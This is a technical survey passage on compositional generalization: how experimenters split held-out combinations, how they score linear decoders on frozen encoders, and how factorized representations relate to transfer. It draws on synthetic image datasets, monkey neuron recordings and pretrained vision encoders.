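Schott and colleagues introduce composition with hearts and squares, but none of their splits involves shape. They split only along variables that have an intuitive order. An extrapolation split for shape would make no sense, since no shape lies beyond a heart the way size 10 lies beyond size 6. A decoder that computes one sum per shape would also have no sum for a shape missing from its fitting set. They also don't split along two-valued variables, such as size in MPI3D, where withholding one value would leave only one for the decoder to learn from. They do split along background colour, though the order of its three values seems hardly more natural than an order of shapes.

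Orientation labels in dSprites are also ambiguous, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Some pictures with a "new" orientation are therefore identical to training pictures with a different label, so no decoder could get them right. Schott and colleagues repeated their tests using only rotations below 90 degrees. Xu and colleagues used the same restriction, which leaves ten orientations.

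Simple worlds allow complete grids, but the robot scene of Dittadi and colleagues does not, because many combinations would make the finger collide with the cube or the floor. About 1.52 billion combinations are physically possible, and the dataset contains one million of them. The dataset's variables are already correlated before anyone withholds a picture.

### Withholding pictures from the decoder or from the encoder

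Experimenters can withhold pictures from the decoder's training data only, or from both the encoder's and the decoder's. This choice affects the meaning of a result more than any other.

In an example from Dittadi and colleagues, the encoder trains on pictures of red and blue cubes, and the decoder for the cube's position is fitted only on the red ones. In the condition they call OOD1, the test pictures show blue cubes, which are new to the decoder but not to the encoder. In OOD2, the cubes are neither red nor blue, so they are new to both. Researchers can also refit the decoder on pictures of a kind that the encoder never saw.

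| Encoder trained on this kind of picture? | Decoder fitted on this kind of picture? | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | New pictures of red cubes | The position is decodable on familiar data |
| Yes | No | Blue cubes (OOD1) | The encoder uses a format for blue cubes that a decoder fitted on red ones can read |
| No | No | Green cubes (OOD2) | The format extends to pictures unlike those in the encoder's training |
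| No | Yes | Green cubes, with a decoder refitted on them | The encoder's output still carries the position, perhaps in another format |

Dittadi and colleagues trained the encoders on eight colours. For OOD1 they fitted the decoders on one colour and tested on the other seven, or fitted on four and tested on the other four. In one version the two groups of four alternated along the colour scale. In another, which they call extrapolation, they fitted the decoders only on high hues and tested on low ones. Hue is circular, so red, at 0 degrees, is right next to the fitted colour at 330 degrees. For OOD2 they tested on four colours missing from the encoders' training data and on 1,809 photographs of the real robot.

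Adding noise to the images during the encoder's training clearly improved the OOD2 scores but had no effect on the OOD1 scores. This makes sense if OOD1 mainly tests the decoder's fit to representations that are already well organized, while OOD2 also tests whether the encoder can handle new input.

When the representation and the decoder are both tested on new pictures, either could cause a failure. Schott and colleagues tested the decoder separately by giving it the true values of the variables instead of a learned representation. Its R² was above 0.99 on every split, so it could extrapolate when its input was correct. A success could also come from a powerful decoder trained on many labels. To limit this, Xu and colleagues fitted linear decoders on between 100 and 1,000 labelled pictures, while Schott and colleagues trained small nonlinear decoders on all the labels in the training set.

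Experimenters usually have no control over the training data of large pretrained encoders. Uselis and colleagues fitted linear decoders to encoders such as CLIP and DINO on 10% of the combinations in a dataset, and tested the decoders on another 10%. They know exactly which combinations were new to the decoder, but it is much harder to establish whether similar combinations appeared in an encoder's training data. The test combinations may therefore have been new to the decoder alone, or to both the decoder and the encoder.

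### Scoring the test

The score on held-out pictures must be compared with the score on familiar ones. An R² of 0.60 is a small drop from 0.65 but a large one from 0.95. The familiar score must come from new pictures of the familiar kind, and from a decoder fitted on about as much data. If the amounts of data differ, the gap may reflect that difference instead of the shift. The random splits of Schott and colleagues allow this comparison because they contain about as many training pictures as the structured splits.

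The experimenters also need to know how well a decoder would do by chance. For a yes-or-no variable with equal numbers of each answer, chance is 50%. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) balances its data this way, averages over ten random seeds, and uses a stricter significance threshold because it tests many variables. As baselines, it fits decoders to the raw pixels and to untrained networks. Some variables, such as whether a photograph is darker than usual, can be decoded even from those.

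In an extrapolation split, the chance level for a numerical variable can be far below the R² of 0 that is often assumed. One way to find it is to shuffle the labels, so that they no longer match the pictures, and refit the decoder. With sizes 1 to 6 in the fitting set, such a decoder can do little better than answer 3.5 every time. Schott and colleagues divide the error by the variance over the whole dataset, which is 8.25 for sizes 1 to 10. On test objects of sizes 7 to 10, always answering 3.5 then gives an R² of −2.18. The decoder that relied on brightness, and overshot, gets −0.35, which is far better than chance but still a poor result. Schott and colleagues and Xu and colleagues set negative scores to 0, which would give both decoders the same score.

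R² also depends on which variance is used in the formula. The test sizes from 7 to 10 have a variance of only 1.25, and with that value the brightness decoder's R² is −7.91 instead of −0.35.

The same decoder scores much better on correlation, with estimates for sizes 7 to 10 that correlate with the true sizes at 0.999. R² is the appropriate score for the claim that one fixed decoder gives the right size everywhere. Correlation is reasonable when the experimenters expect the scale to change and care only about whether the same direction in the representation still tracks size. Kutluozen and colleagues went slightly further and subtracted the average representation of each drawing style before applying the decoder. That step needs pictures in the new style but no labels, whereas their rescaling of the decoder's output needs both.

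An average score over several variables can be high even when the decoder fails on one of them. If six variables have an R² of 0.95 and the seventh, which has unfamiliar values, has an R² of 0, the average is still 0.81. Schott and colleagues therefore ran additional tests in which only one variable had unfamiliar values, and scored that variable separately.

A single split is also weak evidence. A grid with three ordered variables has eight corners, and a decoder may do well when one corner is withheld and badly when another is. Xu and colleagues preferred random splits to hand-picked ones partly because random splits make it easy to vary the proportion of training data. Uselis and colleagues define compositional generalization as requiring the decoder to succeed for every fitting set that the chosen rule allows. In their experiments, they varied the share of combinations used for fitting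 from 0.1% to 99.9%.

Experimenters should choose the splits before they see any results, because with eight corners to choose from, they could easily find a flattering one afterwards. They should also choose the encoder's settings before they see results on the held-out pictures. Schott and colleagues specified the withheld values for each dataset and planned to release the splits. For the encoders that learned without labels of the variables, they chose the settings by a score on the training split, so the held-out pictures did not influence the choice.

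## What must a representation look like for a decoder to work on new combinations?

A decoder for size that is fitted only on red objects works on blue ones only if the encoder represents size in much the same way for both colours. To illustrate this, the table gives two possible representations of the four objects in a world with two sizes and two colours.

| Object | Square | Separate units |
|---|---|---|
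| small red | (−1, −1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| large red | (1, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| small blue | (−1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| large blue | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In the square, one axis is size and the other is colour. Suppose we fit a max-margin decoder for size on the two red objects. They differ only in the size coordinate, so the decoder outputs "large" when that coordinate is positive. The same rule correctly classifies both blue objects.

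Suppose each combination of color and size has its own unit. A linear decoder fitted on all four objects can then classify size perfectly, with weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) that give −1 for small objects and 1 for large ones. If we fit the decoder on the red objects alone, max-margin training gives the weights (−1, 1, 0, 0). Both blue objects then score 0, so the decoder gives both the same answer and gets one of the two right, which is chance. More red pictures wouldn't help, because the red objects use none of the units that the blue objects use.

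One advantage of separate units is that a linear decoder can pick out any group of the four objects, even "small red or large blue". It can't pick out that group in the square, because the two objects are at opposite corners and no straight line separates them from the other two.

A bent square has some of both advantages. It adds a third number to the square's coordinates, which is a for small red and large blue objects and −a for large red and small blue ones. This number lets a linear decoder separate those two pairs. With a = 0.5, a size decoder fitted on the red objects has weights proportional to (1, 0, −0.5). It gives the small blue object −0.75 and the large blue one 0.75, so it classifies both correctly, but by a smaller margin than the red objects, which score −1.25 and 1.25. At a = 1, the four points are equally far apart, as they are with separate units, and both blue objects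 score 0. When a is above 1, the decoder gets both blue objects wrong.

### Held-out conditions in the monkey brain

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) define a variable as abstract if a linear decoder for it performs significantly better on task conditions not used to fit it than it would if each condition's representation were at a random location.

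Two monkeys learned a task with four fractal images. On each trial a monkey saw one image and had to release a button or keep holding it. Two of the images brought a liquid reward for the correct action. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for two of them. Four images under two sets of rules make eight conditions. The set of rules in force, which the researchers call the context, is a hidden variable because no on-screen cue indicated it in the trials they analysed. The monkeys still seemed to keep track of it. After a switch they usually got the first image wrong, but then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules.

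The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus and the rest in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (414) and the anterior cingulate cortex (335). Each area's representation is the vector of its neurons' spike counts in a 900-millisecond window. Few of these neurons were recorded at the same time, so the researchers assembled each vector from different trials of the same condition.

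There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four, and each division defines a two-valued variable. Three of these variables are the context, the reward value and the correct action. The cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) of context takes four steps:

1. Set aside one of the four conditions from each context.
2. Fit a linear decoder for context on trials from the other six conditions.
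3. Measure its accuracy on trials from the two conditions set aside.
4. Repeat this for all 16 ways of choosing the two conditions, and average the results.

For comparison, they measured ordinary decoding accuracy by fitting decoders on some trials from all eight conditions and testing them on other trials from the same conditions.

Their other measure, the parallelism score, needs no decoder. It checks whether a change of context moves the representation in the same direction whatever the other variables are:

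1. Average the trials of each condition, which gives eight points.
2. Pair each condition in one context with a condition in the other, and take the vector from one point to the other. This gives four vectors.
3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between every two of these vectors, and average the six results.
4. Repeat this for all 24 ways of pairing the conditions, and keep the highest average.

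In the example with sizes and colours, the parallelism score for size is 1 in the square, 0.6 in the bent square with a = 0.5, and 0 with separate units.

A high parallelism score usually goes with a high CCGP, but Bernardi and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee one. The four conditions might form a slanted parallelogram, for instance:

- small red (−1.8, −0.6) and large red (0.2, −0.6)
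- small blue (−0.2, 0.6) and large blue (1.8, 0.6)

The step from small to large is (2, 0) in both colours, so the parallelism score is 1. A decoder fitted on the red objects puts its boundary halfway between them, where the first number is −0.8. Both blue objects are above −0.8, so the decoder classifies both as large. It fails because the step from red to blue, (1.6, 1.2), also raises the first number. Transfer can also fail because the held-out conditions are much closer together than the fitted ones, or because trial-to-trial noise tilts the boundary.

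The researchers built two null models to estimate the scores expected by chance. The simpler one shuffles the condition labels across trials, separately for each neuron, which keeps each neuron's distribution of firing rates and destroys almost everything else. They used it for ordinary decoding accuracy and the parallelism score. It is unsuitable for CCGP because beating it shows only that the neurons carry some information about the conditions. For CCGP they used a geometric random model, which moves each condition's cloud of trials to a random location while preserving the total variance among the eight locations and much of the noise within each cloud. Context can typically still be decoded from familiar conditions in such data, but the decoder should transfer to new conditions only by chance. The geometric model is therefore a less tidy version of separate units, which makes it a demanding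 null model.

Just before an image appeared, context and the value of the previous trial were abstract in all three areas. The previous trial's action was abstract in both prefrontal areas. In the hippocampus it was decodable, but its CCGP was not above chance. The two measures differed most clearly after the image appeared, when ordinary decoders identified the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 0.9 accuracy but CCGP was at chance. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the monkey has to mix image and context nonlinearly to decide what to do, and that this might disrupt the simpler geometry, but they say testing this would require more neurons.

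Almost all of the 35 variables could be decoded on familiar conditions. The average accuracy over the 35, called shattering dimensionality, was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the image and about 0.88 after it. The researchers compared these values with a model that puts the eight conditions at the corners of a box, the three-variable version of the square, with sides chosen to reproduce the measured CCGP. Average accuracy was significantly lower for the model than for the monkeys' recordings, so the recorded geometry is more like the bent square than the flat one.

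They also report that CCGP for context was lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake, by 10.7 percentage points in the hippocampus and by 6.9 and 6.5 points in the two prefrontal areas. This links CCGP to behaviour. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 6.9, 6.3 and 5.3 points, which isn't much less, but these drops were not significant because the estimates were far noisier, with standard deviations of 9 to 11 points against 3 to 4 for CCGP. The results are therefore only weak evidence that ordinary decodability is unrelated to behaviour and that the monkeys depend on the abstract format in particular.

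The monkeys had practised all eight conditions many times, so the held-out conditions were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues assume that this kind of transfer is a reasonable stand-in for transfer to conditions that are new to the animal, and they say that testing the assumption would need new experiments.

The measures were also tested on a small neural network whose relevant variables were chosen in advance. It was trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A linear decoder reading the network's last hidden layer could recover all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four almost perfectly, but only the two splits the network was trained to report had a CCGP significantly above chance.

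Later studies looked for abstract formats in other brains. For *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis and colleagues (2024) recorded from neurons in human patients. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) cites that study as part of the evidence that several brain areas encode variables in an abstract format.

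### When training on several tasks produces an abstract format

The variables behind the digit network's two tasks became abstract. Vafidis and colleagues proved that something like this has to happen in a certain class of problems. In these problems, the hidden state of the world is a point with D coordinates, which are the designed variables. The learner receives a series of noisy measurements of the point, each scrambled by the same nonlinear function. It then answers several yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a straight line the point is on (or a flat boundary, if D is more than 2).

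The theorem assumes that the learner gives the correct probability for every answer, that the measurements are noisy, and that the boundaries face in enough different directions to span the space, which takes at least D questions. The learner's internal state must then contain the best available estimate of the point. If the learner computes its answers from that state with a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability), a linear decoder can recover a close approximation of the estimate.

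The proof rests on the fact that a correct probability reveals a distance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the average of t measurements lies a distance m beyond a line. The probability that the true point is also beyond the line is

p = Φ(m √t / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. For σ = 0.2 and t = 4, a distance of 0.1 gives a probability of about 84%, and a distance of 0.2 gives about 98%. One can therefore work back from the probability to the distance, and distances from two lines that aren't parallel fix a point in the plane. This only works with noisy measurements. Without noise the correct probability is always 0 or 1, however far away the line is.

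To test the prediction, they trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each measurement, and GPT-2-type transformers. They then froze the networks, fitted linear decoders for the coordinates on points from three quadrants of the plane, and tested the decoders on the fourth. This is a compositional split for continuous variables. The median r² was 0.96 on the held-out quadrant, compared with 0.97 for decoders fitted on all four.

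Performance was poor when there were fewer questions than variables. The transformers did very well once there were as many questions as variables, while the recurrent networks often needed more. Adding noise during training made the recurrent networks less accurate at their own task but improved the decoders' results on the held-out quadrant. With enough noise, training on 3 questions could match training on 12.

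The guarantee applies to learners that give exactly the right probabilities, though the paper shows that the effect of small independent errors shrinks as the number of questions grows. The guarantee covers only variables that the questions depend on, so an encoder that learned only to sort objects by shape gets no guarantee for size. The theorem allows the axes of the variables to be slanted, as in the parallelogram, and guarantees right angles only when the number of randomly drawn questions is much larger than D.

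### A theorem about what transfer requires

Vafidis and colleagues start from the training and ask what representation it produces. Uselis and colleagues start from successful transfer and ask what the representation must then be like. In their 2026 paper they set three requirements for decoders fitted on a fixed encoder:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, there is some vector for which the decoders would give that combination as their answer.
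- Transferability: whichever allowed fitting set the experimenters use, the decoders are right about every combination in the grid.
- Stability: decoders fitted on different allowed sets give the same probabilities for every input. If one of them is 90% sure that an object is large, so are all the others.

Transferability implies divisibility, and divisibility alone limits how many variables fit into a representation. For example, linear decoders for three two-valued variables in a plane have three straight boundaries, which divide the plane into at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations. In general, k variables need at least k dimensions, however many values each has. Linear decoders therefore cannot get every combination right if the representation is in superposition, with more freely combined variables than dimensions.

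The theorem says that if all three requirements hold, the representation has a linear factorization, meaning that it is a sum of one vector for each variable's value:

representation = u(size) + u(colour) + u(shape) + …

The step from small to large, u(large) − u(small), must also be perpendicular to the step from red to blue, and the same must hold for any other two variables. The square meets both conditions. The slanted parallelogram is also a sum of this kind, but its steps are not perpendicular.

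The theorem covers variables with two values and linear decoders trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The fitting set must be either an anchor combination plus every combination that differs from it in exactly one variable, or any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, as in the earlier discussion of coverage.

The proof uses the fact that, on separable data, this kind of training approaches the max-margin boundary. The weights keep growing and only their direction converges, so the proof fixes their scale by having the objects nearest the boundary score exactly 1 or −1. In an anchor set, one object differs in size from all the others. It is alone on its side of the boundary, so it must be one of the nearest objects and score 1 or −1. Every object in the grid is the odd one out in some allowed set, and stability means that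 the decoder is the same for all of these sets. Every large object therefore scores exactly 1 for size and every small one −1, whatever their colour or shape.

Max-margin weights point along the shortest line between the two groups. On one side this line ends at the odd object. On the other side it ends at some weighted average of the remaining objects. The proof compares two neighbouring anchor sets and shows that this average can't include any object of a different colour or shape. The line must therefore end at the odd object's twin, which differs from it only in size. The step between twins is then the same vector everywhere in the grid, and the representation is a sum of separate parts. Changing the colour leaves the size score unchanged, so the colour step must be perpendicular to the size weights, and these point along the size step. (The paper writes out the proof for anchor sets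 and says that the same mechanism covers the larger sets.)

The converse also holds. If the representation is a sum of parts with perpendicular steps, every large object, and every average of large objects, is at least the length of the size step away from the small ones. A pair of twins for size is exactly that far apart. So every fitting set that contains such a pair produces the same decoder, and that decoder is right on every combination. An anchor set contains such a pair by design. Any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations must also contain one, because the grid has only 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs. With three variables, for example, there are four pairs, so any five objects include both members of at least one.

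Exact factorization depends on stability, which is a strong requirement. With two variables, both rules for the fitting set mean holding out any one of the four objects. The slanted parallelogram fails this test on transferability alone. A size decoder fitted without the large blue object classifies that object correctly, but one fitted without the small blue object misclassifies that object as large.

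The bent square with a = 0.5 passes, because the size and colour decoders are both right about whichever object we hold out. The same is true for any a below about 0.71. Yet the bent square has no linear factorization, because the step from small to large is (2, 0, −1) for red objects and (2, 0, 1) for blue ones. Only stability rules it out. When we leave the large blue object out of the fitting set, the size decoder puts it on the right side of the boundary, but only a third as far away as the nearest fitted objects. The probability that the decoder assigns to this object being large therefore depends on whether the object was in the fitting set.

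Perfect accuracy on every held-out combination thus shows that the representation isn't bent too far, but not that it is exactly factorized. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and suggest relaxing it in future work. They defend it on the grounds that, without it, boundaries can pass arbitrarily close to the data and the regions for some values can become arbitrarily thin, even when the decoders classify every combination correctly. This explains why stability is desirable, but gives no reason to expect it in real encoders. The neurons that Bernardi and colleagues recorded supported transfer for several variables, although their geometry was clearly not an exact box.

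Like the CCGP experiments, the theorem keeps the encoder fixed and refits only the decoder, so it concerns combinations that are new to the decoder. For variables with more than two values, a linear factorization still lets one work out all the parts from a small fitting set and construct correct decoders. But ordinary training may not find those decoders, and the paper does not prove that transfer requires a factorization for such variables.

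### How close pretrained encoders come

Uselis and colleagues then measured how far large image encoders are from this geometry. They tested CLIP and SigLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions, and DINO models, which are trained on images alone. The images came from dSprites with ten colours added, the photographs in MPI3D, and PUG-Animal, a set of realistic animal renderings that vary in species, background, size and texture. Most of these variables have more than two values, so the survey tests a natural extension of the theorem.

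To estimate the vector for a value such as "red", they averaged the centred representations of all red pictures. They then added up the estimated vectors for each picture's values and calculated how much of the variance in the representations these sums explain. An R² of 1 means a perfect linear factorization. Before calculating R², they projected the representations onto the directions that the linear decoders use, since an encoder may carry a lot of information unrelated to the dataset's variables. They also rescaled the representations so that every remaining direction had the same variance. Without rescaling, one strong variable can keep R² high even when another is missing. In a made-up example where the representation contained no information about one of two variables, R² was 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

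| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the linear factorization | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Similarity of directions between different variables | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

The pretrained encoders consistently had higher R² values than the untrained one, but those values were still far below 1. A sum of parts describes their representations only partly, even within the directions the decoders use.

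The similarity between variables is the average absolute cosine between their directions, so 0 means they are all perpendicular. The average similarity between directions within the same variable was 0.53 to 0.55. Directions for different variables are much closer to perpendicular in the pretrained encoders than in the untrained one, but they still overlap somewhat. Random directions in 768 dimensions, a common size for these encoders, would have an average similarity of only about 0.03.

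The survey also compared R² with the decoders' average accuracy on unseen combinations, using the 10% fitting and test sets described earlier. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher R² tended to be more accurate, and the untrained encoder scored low on both. The pattern held when the share of combinations used for fitting changed, although it flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum, especially on dSprites and MPI3D.

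This agrees with the theorem but doesn't show that factorization causes the transfer, since better-trained encoders might be better at both. Part of the correlation may also come from the method, because the same decoders determine both the accuracy and the directions that count towards R². For example, if each object has a separate unit, decoders fitted on all four objects have the weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) for size and (−1, −1, 1, 1) for colour. Projected onto these two directions, the objects form a perfect square with an R² of 1, although a decoder fitted on only the red objects is at chance on the blue ones. R² is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which combinations the researchers used to fit the decoders.

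## How do encoders trained on synthetic images fare on held-out combinations and values?

The pretraining data for the encoders in the previous section may have included the combinations held out from their decoders. Experimenters who train a small encoder from scratch on dSprites or Shapes3D can withhold combinations or values from the encoder too.

Schott and colleagues did this with 17 learning approaches and more than 2,000 trained networks. Four of the approaches learn a code of ten numbers without the variables' true values, and the researchers then fit a small nonlinear decoder to the frozen code. Another ten train a network to output the variables directly, so its last layer serves as the decoder. The other three do the same but start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives the median R² of the 17 approaches on each split, with the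 best score in brackets.

| Dataset | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.46 (0.68) |
| dSprites, rotations below 90 degrees | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.53 (0.99) | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.69 (0.78) |
| MPI3D, photographs | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.23 (0.72) | 0.09 (0.54) |

Most approaches did well on the random splits. Interpolation was easy on the two rendered datasets, but extrapolation was hard on all three. Part of the extrapolation failure on MPI3D was unavoidable, because the test set includes an object colour and a background colour that were absent from the training set. The numbers assigned to these colours are arbitrary, so a network can't tell from the image that a new colour is number 6.

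Most MPI3D scores changed little when the researchers repeated the tests on simulated pictures of the same scenes, so the use of photographs doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Pretraining on ImageNet helped in some cases. On MPI3D, it raised a ResNet-50's extrapolation score from 0.22 to 0.54 but left its composition score about the same (0.26 before, 0.24 after).

### Why the composition scores differ so much

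Schott and colleagues conclude that generalization gets worse as datasets become more realistic. But the three composition splits also differ in how new the held-out combinations are.

In Shapes3D, every training picture has the first value of at least one of four variables (floor colour, wall colour, object colour and viewing angle). The fifth floor colour and the seventh wall colour, for example, occur together in training when the object has its first colour. Every combination of values for two or three of these variables occurs in training, so only combinations of all four are new. In dSprites the rule involves three variables (orientation and the two positions), and every pair of values still occurs. In MPI3D it involves only the two positions, so the test pictures contain new pairs. The median scores fall in the same order, from 1.00 to 0.53 to 0.24, although each training set contains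 a similar share of the pictures (26% to 32%). This fits the finding of Uselis, Dittadi and Oh that the diversity of combinations matters more than the amount of data, but realism and novelty change together across these datasets, so we can't separate their effects.

The type of network matters too. On the dSprites composition split, a fully connected network scored −0.09 and an ordinary convolutional network scored 0.53. CoordConv, a convolutional network that also receives the coordinates of each pixel, scored 0.99. The training images therefore contained enough information for a network to pass the test, but most networks failed to use it.

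### Where the wrong predictions fall

Schott and colleagues also ran tests in which only one variable had unfamiliar values. The networks still predicted the other variables almost as well as on a random split, though with more variation between runs. Most of the error was in predicting the unfamiliar variable, so an encoder that predicts the wrong size for a very large object can still predict its position correctly.

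The errors had a consistent direction. For each prediction, the researchers compared its distance from the average value with the true value's distance from the same average:

ratio = |predicted value − average| / |true value − average|

Suppose the training objects have sizes from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.5, and the network estimates 5.5 for an object of size 10. The ratio is (5.5 − 3.5) / (10 − 3.5), or 0.31. Nearly all of the measured ratios were between 0 and 1, so the networks' estimates were too close to the average, and they tended to stay within the range of values seen in training. The linear decoder that relied on brightness in the earlier example made the opposite mistake, estimating 15.1 for an object of size 10.

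Different networks made similar mistakes. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, their predictions for the withheld values had correlations of 0.57 or more with one another and −0.48 or less with the true values. This is worse than an error of scale, which would have left the correlation with the true values positive. Adding distortions such as noise and blur to the training images did not significantly improve extrapolation.

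### Does it help to give each variable its own coordinate?

A code is disentangled if each variable has its own coordinate, so that changing the object's size changes only one number. Most attempts to learn such codes without labels use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, and a learned generator rebuilds the picture from them. The β-VAE puts extra weight, β, on a penalty that limits how much information the numbers carry and encourages them to be independent.

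Researchers had good reason to expect these codes to handle new combinations. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued that a model that has learned the separate factors should be able to recombine values seen in training. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a model retrained on handwritten digits without certain combinations, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, could still reconstruct them. But *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this experiment did not vary the degree of disentanglement, so a model with an entangled code might have done just as well.

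Schott and colleagues tested four code-learning approaches, all designed to disentangle. On MPI3D, the composition scores of these approaches ranged from −0.17 to 0.11, below the 0.35 of an ordinary convolutional network trained with labels. Across the four approaches, more disentangled codes tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.63, though its strength varied by dataset and split. However, the researchers measured disentanglement on the codes of both training and test pictures. If a code keeps one coordinate per variable on the test pictures, a decoder is almost certain to work on them, so we can't infer from the correlation whether disentanglement on the training pictures alone would have predicted success.

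The small nonlinear decoder fitted to the frozen codes probably did not cause the low scores. It worked on every split when it received the true values of the variables, and it also worked when the researchers flipped the signs of its inputs. But they did not test it on stretched or mixed versions of the true values, so it may have contributed to the failures on codes that were only partly disentangled.

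Xu and colleagues used linear decoders and random splits, and found no benefit from disentanglement. On dSprites, increasing β generally raised the disentanglement scores and lowered the decoders' scores on new combinations. In most cases the best setting was β = 0, which removes the penalty. Decoders tended to do better on the wider layers just before or after the ten-number code than on the code itself.

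A strong penalty (a high β) may discard information. Montero and Ludwig's group found that models with a higher β reconstructed even their training images less accurately. If the code no longer represents size accurately, a decoder will do worse on both familiar and unfamiliar combinations. A lower score at high β is therefore weak evidence that disentanglement itself harms generalization to new combinations.

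Xu and colleagues got better results from a different kind of bottleneck. They trained one network to encode an image as a message of discrete symbols, typically up to ten, and a second network to reconstruct the image from the message. They then fitted linear decoders to the features the second network computed from the message. With 100 or 500 labels on dSprites, these features beat every VAE representation. But the usual measure of how compositional such messages are did not strongly predict which models would do well.

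### What correlated training data does to the code

A penalty that favours independent coordinates can favour the wrong axes when variables are correlated in the training data. Suppose size and brightness each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A code with one coordinate for each would have strongly correlated coordinates. The sum and difference of size and brightness are uncorrelated, so the penalty can favour a code that uses those instead.

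This doesn't have to harm a linear decoder, which can recover size as half of the sum plus half of the difference. But the variance of the difference is only 0.2, compared with 3.8 for the sum, so an encoder under pressure to save space may drop it. Half of the sum is then the best estimate of size, with an R² of 0.95 on familiar pictures. If the correlation in the test pictures is ρ, the score becomes

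R² = 0.5 + 0.5ρ

This gives 0.50 when size and brightness are unrelated and 0.05 when their correlation is reversed.

Träuble and colleagues trained disentanglement models on correlated data. According to Schott and colleagues' summary, the learned codes mirrored the correlation despite the pressure to disentangle. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) describes this effect in generated pictures. Its models were trained on Shapes3D pictures in which colour and shape were correlated, then used to reconstruct objects with new pairings. The baseline models mostly got the colour right, but often produced the shape that had accompanied that colour in training.

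Completely new values cause a similar problem. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) argues that it is unreasonable to expect a VAE's encoder to correctly interpret a cube colour that was absent from its training. The generator always produced cubes in colours from the training set. Schott and colleagues note that disentanglement was only slightly correlated with the decoders' scores in Dittadi and colleagues' tests on new cube colours and real photographs.

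### Reading a variable and drawing it

When a model reconstructs an image incorrectly, the encoder may have misread a variable, or the code may have been right but the learned generator couldn't produce the combination. Only the first kind of error is evidence about what a decoder could read from the representation.

The 2021 experiments by Montero and colleagues measured reconstruction, so they could not tell the two apart in an ordinary VAE. The researchers withheld increasingly large parts of dSprites:

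- Recombination-to-element: one of 243 blocks of combinations, for example ellipses of certain sizes and angles in one corner.
- Recombination-to-range: every square in the right half of the picture, or about a sixth of the dataset.
- Extrapolation: every object in the right half.

All the models could reconstruct images from the small held-out block, but none could do so for the two larger gaps. More disentangled models were no more likely to succeed, but they failed differently. Models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled models drew the most similar shape they had seen there. The researchers then removed the encoder and gave a generator the true values of the variables. It still failed in the same two cases, so reconstruction can fail even when the code is perfect.

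They also trained a model to copy one property from one picture to another, which requires handling the variables separately. The error on the output picture (a negative log-likelihood, so lower is better) was 36.6 in training and 13.7 on the small missing block. With the squares missing from the right half, it rose from 50 in training to 346 on the held-out pictures, and with everything missing there, it rose from 32 to about 19,139.

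Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, examined how a generator goes wrong when its latent code is perfect. They trained a convolutional network to draw a blurry dot at exact x and y coordinates, which were encoded by separate units. The training dots covered a square frame around an empty centre, so the training set included every x and every y value but no pair from the central region.

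Given the coordinates of a dot in the centre, the network drew several dots elsewhere, each matching the requested x or the requested y. The output was close to a blend of training pictures with the right x and training pictures with the right y. Linear decoders for x and y became less accurate only gradually from layer to layer, so the failure did not come from a sudden loss of the coordinates inside the network.

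Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One forced the network to turn each coordinate into a simple two-dimensional pattern early on. The other added pictures of vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing one coordinate by itself. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at new positions, but after training on a modest number of ordinary dots as well, it drew only the intersection. The number of training pictures needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to the image's width when the training set included stripes, and to the cube of the width when it contained only dots.

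### When the encoder itself misreads a combination

Montero, Bowers and colleagues examined the encoder's output directly in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). Their models were highly disentangled on the training pictures, which excluded squares on the right side of the image in dSprites, certain colours of one shape in Shapes3D, and cylinders in part of the vertical range in MPI3D. The codes of the withheld pictures shifted towards those of familiar combinations, especially on the first two datasets, so the generator was not the only part at fault.

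Encoders also failed when the researchers removed the generator and trained them to output the true values. In a third version, the researchers trained a full model on all the pictures, froze its generator, and retrained only the encoder on the restricted set, but that encoder failed too. The reconstructions usually had the right position and colour but the wrong shape, so the result of a decoding test on these pictures would depend heavily on which variable the experimenters scored.

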